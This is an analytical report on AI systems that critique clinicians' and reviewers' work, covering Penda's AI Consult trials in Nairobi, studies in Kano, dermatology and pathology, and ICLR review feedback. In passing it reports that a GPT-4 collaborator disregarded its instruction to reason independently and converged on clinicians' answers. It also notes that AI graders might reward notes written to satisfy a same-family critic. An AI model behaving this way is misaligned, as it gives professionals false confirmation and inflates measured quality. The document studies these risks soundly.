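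In such cases the critic applies a defensible standard in the wrong place. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review the first version's advice and found comparable mistakes, including two that a test on textbook cases would have missed. The critic read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are expected.

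Some faults appeared only after the launch. Penda sent staff to watch clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool answered more slowly when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers then cut the average delay to under three seconds. To keep delays short, Penda also prioritized speed over the extra accuracy that a slower reasoning model might offer.

Penda also had to change its clinicians' habits. Some wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, too late for an alert to prevent anything, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The change was sensible, but it meant the clinic was adapting its work to the critic, which can lengthen visits. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without. In a later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not be permanent.

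### Shadow mode and two deaths

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. To provide a baseline, it ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the other half, recording what the tool would have displayed. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. After Penda improved the software's reliability and began coaching clinicians and ranking them by their unresolved alerts, the rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed near 40% in the shadow group.

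An organisation can also use shadow mode before a launch to count how many flags a given threshold produces and have reviewers check a sample of flagged and unflagged cases. But this won't show how people will react. Nobody closes an alert in shadow mode, so the cycle of red windows would never have started.

When the software runs in shadow mode on live patients, it may also record a correct warning that nobody sees. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five from the shadow group and seven from the group with alerts, and each group had one death. In the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the other group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the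 first month, when the software had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and a second check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and the red windows didn't always appear.

Korom and colleagues report that both deaths were potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. That judgement is open to hindsight bias, since anyone investigating a reported death already knows the outcome. Red alerts also appeared at the first check in nearly half of all visits, so finding one before a death proves little. But in these two cases the alerts concerned the patients' most worrying signs, which makes them stronger evidence than alerts about an incomplete history would be.

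The safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, but they depend on staff noticing a problem. An unnecessary test or a slightly worse drug would rarely lead to a report. An organisation planning a shadow trial should decide beforehand who will read the red flags hidden from clinicians, how soon, and when that person must alert the clinician. If it can't spare anyone, it can run the critic on finished visits instead.

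### The 2025 quality study

Korom and colleagues used this rollout to compare 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the group sizes in their tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI reports 20,859 visits for the group with alerts, while the figure in the paper is 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main results, which come from physicians' blinded ratings of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

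In the main period, from March, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (plausible range 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in the group with alerts. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits by the paper's calculation, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without alerts and 49% of visits with them. Either care remained poor in about half of all visits, or the physicians, 79 of whom came from outside Kenya, applied a standard that the clinics couldn't meet.

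The result was weaker in the first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group with alerts, a difference compatible with no effect. Penda was still repairing the software then and had not begun its coaching. The later improvement should therefore be credited to the whole programme, and a clinic that bought only the software shouldn't expect to match it.

AI Consult uses a model from OpenAI, which paid for the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and reporting, and advised Penda on developing the tool. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not. Blinding helps protect the ratings from bias, but it could not hide how much a clinician had written. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the group with alerts and 490 in the other. The physicians saw only the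 notes, and the largest improvement they found, a 32% reduction in errors, was in history-taking, where writing more helps the ratings most.

The study's AI graders provide another reason to suspect that part of the benefit lay in the notes. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same rating instructions as the physicians:

| Reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
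|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

AI Consult also ran on an OpenAI model, and clinicians who saw its alerts could revise an entry until the model no longer flagged it. A grader that favored similar answers would score those revisions higher even where a physician saw no improvement in care. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize for it.

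They also note that the models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, and suggest that AI ratings could make larger studies affordable. However, a grader that agrees well with physicians overall can still be too generous to one of two groups, which would bias a comparison between them. Before replacing physician graders with an AI, an organisation should check how well the two agree on work done with the critic and, separately, on work done without it. It should also avoid using a grader from the same family of models as the critic.

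### Learning, or writing for the critic

The share of visits in which at least one field's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with alerts but stayed between 45% and 50% in the shadow group. If Penda's changes to the thresholds had caused the fall, the shadow group's share should have fallen too, so the clinicians with alerts must have changed what they entered.

Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The best evidence for their view is that first-check red alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points. A clinician can't easily avoid a red alert about an unnecessary antibiotic by writing a longer note, and the physicians did find fewer inappropriate medicines in this group. But clinicians may also have learned which phrases prevented alerts. Penda could test whether the new habits last by hiding the alerts from these clinicians for a month.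 Somebody would have to examine the patients to find out whether care had improved as well as the notes.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI feedback at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's criticism. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

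Senior physicians from a university and its teaching hospital then reviewed 59 of the cases using only the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the AI's feedback reduced that by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which again could have been due to chance.

The researchers picked these 59 cases because the first physician had judged the original plan very harmful or had rated the two versions differently, so the cases are not typical. The readers may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the senior physicians expected more benefit from extra treatment. The Kano health workers also had less training than Penda's clinical officers. The result therefore doesn't show that the improvement in Nairobi existed only in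 the records, but it does show that reviewers of notes can report a large improvement that a physician who met the patient can't see. Abaluck and colleagues criticize the Penda study for this reason, arguing that a review of records can't account for what the clinician missed or chose not to write down.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

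The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77).

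The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the AI. The raw figures give:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that allows each clinic and each clinical officer a different underlying failure rate. This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while at Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at the clinics with many AI visits did worse for unrelated reasons, such as being sicker on arrival, the AI group's raw rate would look too high. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

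| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group had a lower failure rate in each clinic but a higher one overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate (an example of Simpson's paradox). The adjusted odds ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 that includes no effect. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the actual count of failures was slightly higher with the AI.

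The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. That is because many primary care patients get better with little treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change few outcomes, as his colleague Alastair Denniston explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Penda had also offered the first version of AI Consult across its clinics since 2024, so some clinicians in the control group had presumably learned from it, which would shrink any difference.

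The notes did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in more specific measures, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics appropriately, although the numbers were too small to rule one out. The trial therefore leaves the question from Kano open, because better notes do not prove that patients benefited.

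### A thousand red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. It also judged whether the clinician had followed the advice. The trial's flow diagram combines the two:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
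|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The 91.8% comes from the panel's ratings of the advice, so it doesn't measure how many flags were right. Advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician has made no mistake. For example, a recommendation to explain the warning signs of dehydration to a mother would pass even if the clinician had already done so but not written it down. To count false flags, the panel would have had to judge the clinician's original decision separately.

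The quality study comes closer to such a count, because its physicians rated the visits without seeing the alerts. They found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where AI Consult's final verdict on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was similar for all three colours (29% after red, 33% after yellow and 31% after green). An organisation with these results could reasonably keep the red alerts about treatment, where the verdicts were more informative, and turn those about tests into optional notices.

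The panel also judged whether clinicians had been justified in how they responded to each alert, and found that they had in only 28.4% of cases. It approved 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 that followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 that rejected it. The low approval rate may largely reflect the panel's view of the advice rather than a separate judgment of the clinicians. Of the 195 fully compliant responses, 180 followed safe advice and 15 followed neutral or unsafe advice, the same numbers that the panel approved and faulted. The published totals don't show whether these are the same cases. If they are, the panel was asking whether the advice was good and then whether the clinician had obeyed it, which makes the AI's advice the standard for the clinician's conduct.

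That would be especially unfair in the 573 visits where the clinician followed the advice in part. A red alert often contains several recommendations. In one example from the quality study, a two-year-old's blood test showed anaemia that the clinician had not included in the diagnosis. The alert recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron tests or questions about diet, and adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician corrected the main omission by adding iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final record lists no iron tests. The clinician may have had a good reason to skip them, such as their cost to the family, and a reviewer with only the record would not have known.

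Unsafe advice was rare in the sample, but Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If a third of those visits produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, there would be about 5,600 such alerts a year. Clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe advice, compared with 22% of the safe advice. But they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice (21% and 20% of cases), and acted on at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of the 42 cases. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 cases of unsafe advice.

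In the safety study of the first version, 30 physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Agweyu and colleagues calculate that 58% of the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, but that clinicians acted on beneficial advice in only 22% of the cases where they could have. Taken at face value, clinicians were more than twice as likely to accept bad advice as good.

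There is a less alarming explanation, because the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that many were matters of judgement and most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. Such advice ends up in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas good advice that contradicts the clinician requires them to change the plan. In many of these cases, the AI critic had missed an error, so the clinician had no flag to reject. The comparison therefore can't show that clinicians prefer bad advice, but it does suggest that an AI's approval can leave a mistake in place, which is a reason to be careful with the green tick.

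Penda's own earlier audit of the first version found no unsafe advice in 99 usable cases. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of a random sample that size containing none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers almost certainly applied different standards. A clinic that audits its own critic should have outsiders rate some of the same cases.

The Kano study is the most direct test of whether professionals can filter a critic's advice. Abaluck and colleagues compared each of the AI's recommendations with the decision of the physician who examined the patient. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They had been trained to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

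## Showing the criticism so that professionals neither obey nor ignore it

Knowing that the AI could be wrong did not make the health workers in Kano good at filtering its advice. Staff who are told to trust a critic more will accept more of its mistakes as well as its corrections, and staff who are told to trust it less will reject more of both. A good presentation helps people tell correct flags from incorrect ones, and an organisation can only find out whether its presentation does this by measuring how people respond to correct and incorrect flags separately.

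### Two rates of good reliance

The obvious figure to collect is the share of flags that professionals follow, but it mixes the two kinds. Suppose 70% of a critic's flags are right. A team that follows 70% of them may be accepting every right flag and rejecting every wrong one, or it may be accepting seven in ten of both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises simple agreement rates for this reason. About ten of the studies it covers use a pair of rates that, according to *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Both require the professional to record an answer before seeing the AI's:

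- The adoption rate ("relative AI reliance" in the research) covers cases where the professional was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the professional switched to the AI's answer.
- The resistance rate ("relative self-reliance") covers cases where the professional was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the professional kept the original answer.

Ideally, the adoption rate and the resistance rate would both be 100%. Someone who always obeys the AI has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. The Nairobi figures on red alerts can't be used to calculate either rate, because they don't show which clinicians were right to begin with.

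### The dermatology study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model answers from passages it retrieves from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. When CORA's answer differs from the physician's, it works as a simple flag, though CORA doesn't comment on the physician's reasoning.

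The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They were selective, with an adoption rate of 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and a resistance rate of 64.6% (31 of 48), but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. In the other six cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, CORA had apparently agreed with it.

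Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had some reason to trust the citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought the citations supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. In the 23 cases where CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer 15 times.

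The resistance figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The plausible ranges, 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, do not overlap, so a difference probably exists, but its size is very uncertain. Its cause is also unclear, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. No group received CORA's advice without its citations, so the study can't show that removing citations would restore resistance. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, and reconsidering alone might have produced part of the gain in accuracy.

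### When a review lowers accuracy

The physicians adopted good advice and resisted bad advice at almost the same rate, but they corrected far more answers than they spoiled because they often needed help and CORA was usually right. CORA could correct a physician in 171 cases and mislead one in only 48.

The same two rates lower accuracy when the professional is more reliable than the critic. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, the professional is right 95% of the time and the critic 80%, and their errors are independent. The professional is wrong and the critic right in 5% × 80% = 4% of cases. The professional adopts the correction in 64.3% of those, which adds about 2.6 percentage points to accuracy. The professional is right and the critic wrong in 95% × 20% = 19% of cases. The professional accepts the critic's wrong answer in 35.4% of those, which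 subtracts about 6.7 points. Overall, the review lowers accuracy by about 4 points, from 95% to 91%.

If a is the share of cases the professional gets right, q is the share the critic gets right, A is the adoption rate and R is the resistance rate, then:

Gain = (1 − a) × q × A

Loss = a × (1 − q) × (1 − R)

The review improves accuracy only if the gain exceeds the loss, which is the same as:

[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)] > (1 − R) / A

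The left side compares the critic's odds of being right with the professional's. The right side is about 0.55 for the dermatology rates, so a critic can be somewhat less accurate than the professional and still help. The margin shrinks quickly as the professional gets better:

| Professional's accuracy alone | Critic's accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 83% |
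| 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 98% |

A more persuasive display can raise these thresholds. If every flag came with convincing-looking evidence, and the rates moved to the 76.9% and 34.8% that Chanda and colleagues found with apparent support, the professional who is right 95% of the time would need a critic that is right 94% of the time.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, since a case that is hard for a doctor is often hard for the software too. In the dermatology study, CORA was wrong in 20% of the cases that physicians had answered wrongly and in 9% of those they had answered correctly. Shared errors give the critic fewer chances to correct the professional. In the worst version of the example, the critic misses every case that the professional misses, so the gain is zero and the loss is still 5.3 points. An organisation that has tested its critic on past cases doesn't need to assume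 independence, because it can count how often the critic was right when the professional was wrong, and the reverse.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A clinic might accept a fall in overall accuracy if the corrected errors were missed cancers and the new ones led only to unnecessary repeat scans. It would then multiply the gain and the loss by the harm each kind of error does.

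The adoption and resistance rates will also vary between professionals. An expert who is right 95% of the time will probably resist wrong advice more often than physicians who were right 71% of the time. Such an expert would need a resistance rate of at least 86% to break even with the critic in the example.

### Trials of wrong advice

AI literacy training doesn't guarantee that kind of resistance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the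 recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians scored 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was presumably about twice the average. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

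The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. Some of the 14 points may reflect the lost benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also doesn't show whether training reduced the harm.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, come closer to measuring how often advice displaces a correct judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a sound estimate with a wrong one after inaccurate advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% of cases in which dermatologists failed to resist bad advice, because it is a share of all cases, including the many in which the AI gave no bad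 advice. The comparable figure for the dermatology study is 17 of 736, or 2.3%.

Half of the pathologists' estimates were under time pressure. Wrong advice did not displace sound estimates more often then, but the resulting errors were larger. Overall, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier number did. This matters for any critic that proposes a figure, such as a dose or a credit limit. A professional can reject the suggested figure as too high and still move halfway towards it without counting that as deference. Researchers measure the movement with the "weight of advice":

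Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more.

### Committing to an answer first

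*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups. Some make people weigh the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI's reasoning or how certain it is. The simplest remedy in the first group is to have the professional record a judgement before seeing the AI's opinion. This should suit an AI critic, which reviews a decision somebody has already made.

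In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared consulting an AI before and after answering, using 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's suggested diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then write a comparison that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. The clinicians could question it before finalising their answers.

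Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary sources alone. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. However, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI went second, clinicians' scores on those two parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

These results don't settle which order is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided clinicians, so almost anything that made clinicians follow it more would have raised their scores. The researchers didn't deliberately insert wrong advice, and an independent first judgement should help most when the advice is wrong. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the clinicians who later received the AI's second opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking about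 the case twice.

In the trial, the AI's opinion also shifted towards the clinician's when it had seen the clinician's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group, matched by case description. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the clinician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The AI had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's, but it evidently did not.

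An AI critic has to read the professional's conclusion in order to criticise it, and that conclusion can influence the critic's own answer. A doctor who has missed a diagnosis may see the AI produce the same list of possible diagnoses, apparently independently, and take that as confirmation. Running the model twice would keep the doctor's conclusion out of its first answer. In the first run, the model receives only the facts of the case, and the software stores its answer. In the second, it compares that answer with the doctor's. The first run is still only partly independent, because the facts reflect what the doctor chose to examine and record.

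Recording an answer first didn't fully protect the professionals either, since CORA's users had all done so and still abandoned correct answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar sequence with 28 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease alone, then again after seeing ten suggestions from a model, and once more after reading its reasoning. The model helped the less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When its suggestions omitted the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. The specialists' result is roughly what the break-even condition predicts, although a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

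Another way to keep professionals using their own judgement is to show criticism only on request. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* cites 2025 research in which people were less easily misled by AI advice they had asked for than by advice that appeared unprompted. But clinicians at Penda often did not use the version that gave criticism only on request. A hospital could make review automatic for the most dangerous errors and optional for the rest.

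### Evidence and explanations

An unexplained flag gives the professional nothing to check, but the dermatology results suggest that a plausible source can discourage checking. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each with no AI, a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it.

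Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The ranked list had the worst effect when GPT-4 was wrong. When both its leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 80% of cases with the list, compared with about 30% with either of the other formats. This is surprising because medical schools teach doctors to list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis.

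But the formats also changed the quality of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item counted. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison dropped some of the cases where the AI's help mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. The 80% and 30% figures count any match with the AI's diagnosis, including by radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone.

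Organisations therefore have no good reason to assume that longer explanations make professionals more discerning. The most useful evidence a critic can offer is probably something the professional can check quickly, such as the exact line of the guideline next to the fact in the record that conflicts with it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and give a warning when the search for evidence has gone poorly. Neither suggestion has been tested in a trial of this kind, and a model that picks a misleading source may also label it as proof.

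### Asking a question instead of naming a fault

The largest test of AI criticism phrased as questions and suggestions comes from scientific peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference. Researchers randomly chose about half of its nearly 45,000 reviews to receive feedback from a system of five language models. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could comment on vague criticism, apparent misunderstandings of the paper, or unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

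One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to results for Llama 2 already in the paper and asked whether they answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. Telling the reviewer that they had overlooked the results might have been a false accusation, while asking allowed for the possibility that they had meant something else.

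Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. Thakkar and colleagues drew those pairs from reviewers who had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't describe the average review that received feedback. Overall, reviewers used fewer than one in five of the suggestions they received.

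We can't calculate adoption and resistance rates from the experiment, since nobody established which reviews were right about the papers. Feedback made reviews longer and more specific, but it had no significant effect on average scores or the share of papers accepted. Every reviewer in the feedback group received feedback in the same polite style, so the experiment can't show whether questions work better than statements. To test that, researchers would have to send some reviewers the same objections as blunt corrections.

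Limiting the system's comments may have mattered as much as their tone. One of the five models removed superficial or nitpicking comments, and the system could report a misunderstanding only if it could quote the passage that the reviewer had missed, so it seldom reported any. Reviewers who received fewer comments also used a larger share of them. In terms of the break-even condition, withholding uncertain criticism loses some corrections but misleads fewer people who were right.

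Some reviewers resented the feedback even though it was polite. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers who had received AI feedback and interviewed nine. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. One interviewee complained that the AI was "like a critic" and said he wouldn't go back and revise once he had finished writing. Others found the suggestions too general or thought their reviews were already clear. About 57% of those surveyed said they had revised, twice the share in the full experiment, so the survey probably attracted people who took the feedback more seriously than most.

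Researchers have described a "role reversal" in which the AI prompts people to elaborate on and justify their judgements. Phrasing criticism as a question doesn't prevent reversed oversight if the professional has to answer it. Software can also produce questions easily, while each one can take a person several minutes to answer. Questions make false flags harder to count too, because a question is not strictly false. When testing a critic, an organisation should count a question as a false flag if the record already answered it or if the answer could not have affected the decision.

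### Giving reasons for an override or a change

None of these studies tested a rule that professionals must give a reason for overriding the AI, although some Chinese courts require written reasons from judges in a similar position. Such a rule might make people read a flag carefully before dismissing it, but it also encourages deference, because complying is quicker than writing a reason.

In the break-even example, where the professional is right 95% of the time and the critic 80%, raising the adoption rate by 10 points adds 0.4 points of accuracy, while lowering the resistance rate by 10 points subtracts 1.9. A rule about overrides would therefore have to increase adoption almost five times as much as it reduced resistance to break even. In the dermatology study, where physicians made more mistakes than in this example and the AI made fewer, a 10-point change in adoption would change accuracy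 by 2.3 points, and a 10-point change in resistance by only 0.7. The same rule could therefore improve accuracy for trainees with a strong critic and reduce it for specialists with a weak one.

Chanda and colleagues instead propose testing a check before a physician revises an answer. The physician might have to identify the fact in the record that justifies the change. This would protect correct first judgements but could also discourage good corrections. A third option is to ask professionals for one line of explanation whether they keep or change the decision, so that neither choice is easier.

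An organisation can compare these rules without risk to patients by using past cases and a mixture of right and deliberately wrong flags. It assigns the rules at random, and professionals record their own decisions before responding to the flags. The test needs many wrong flags on correct decisions, because the 48 such cases in the dermatology study were too few to measure resistance precisely. The professionals should know that some flags will be wrong, but not which ones. This may make them more suspicious than they would be at work, so the resistance rate is likely to be higher in the test than in live use.

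## Deciding who sees the verdicts: ranking, resentment and defensive work

The software usually keeps a record of each flag and of what the professional did next, even after the professional closes the flag. A manager can turn months of this private advice into a table of names without reading a single case. Having an AI check the work is also much cheaper than having people do it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had both an AI and people grade about 4,000 picture captions. The AI's grading cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three graduate students took 54 hours each on average and cost $6,480. At such prices, an organisation may start counting flags simply because it can, which makes professionals answerable to whoever reads the count.

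### Penda's "left in red" rate

Penda's managers could look up the notes, colours and final entries for more than 8,000 AI checks a day. That was far too many to read, so they relied on the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's last verdict on at least one part of the record was still red.

The alerts made little difference to this rate in the first month. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring sound advice. From March 2025, Penda told each clinician with the tool their own rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into. According to Korom and colleagues, many were surprised by their position. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others weekly, training sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care, and managers praised the clinicians and clinics that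 used the tool well. The rate roughly halved, to 20% of visits, with no such fall in the shadow group.

The improvement was uneven. At the tenth percentile, where about 90% of clinicians had a higher rate, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. The middle of the group also improved, but the clinicians with the highest rates slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged from the tool. Their rank may also have discouraged them, or the tool's instructions may have fitted their patients badly.

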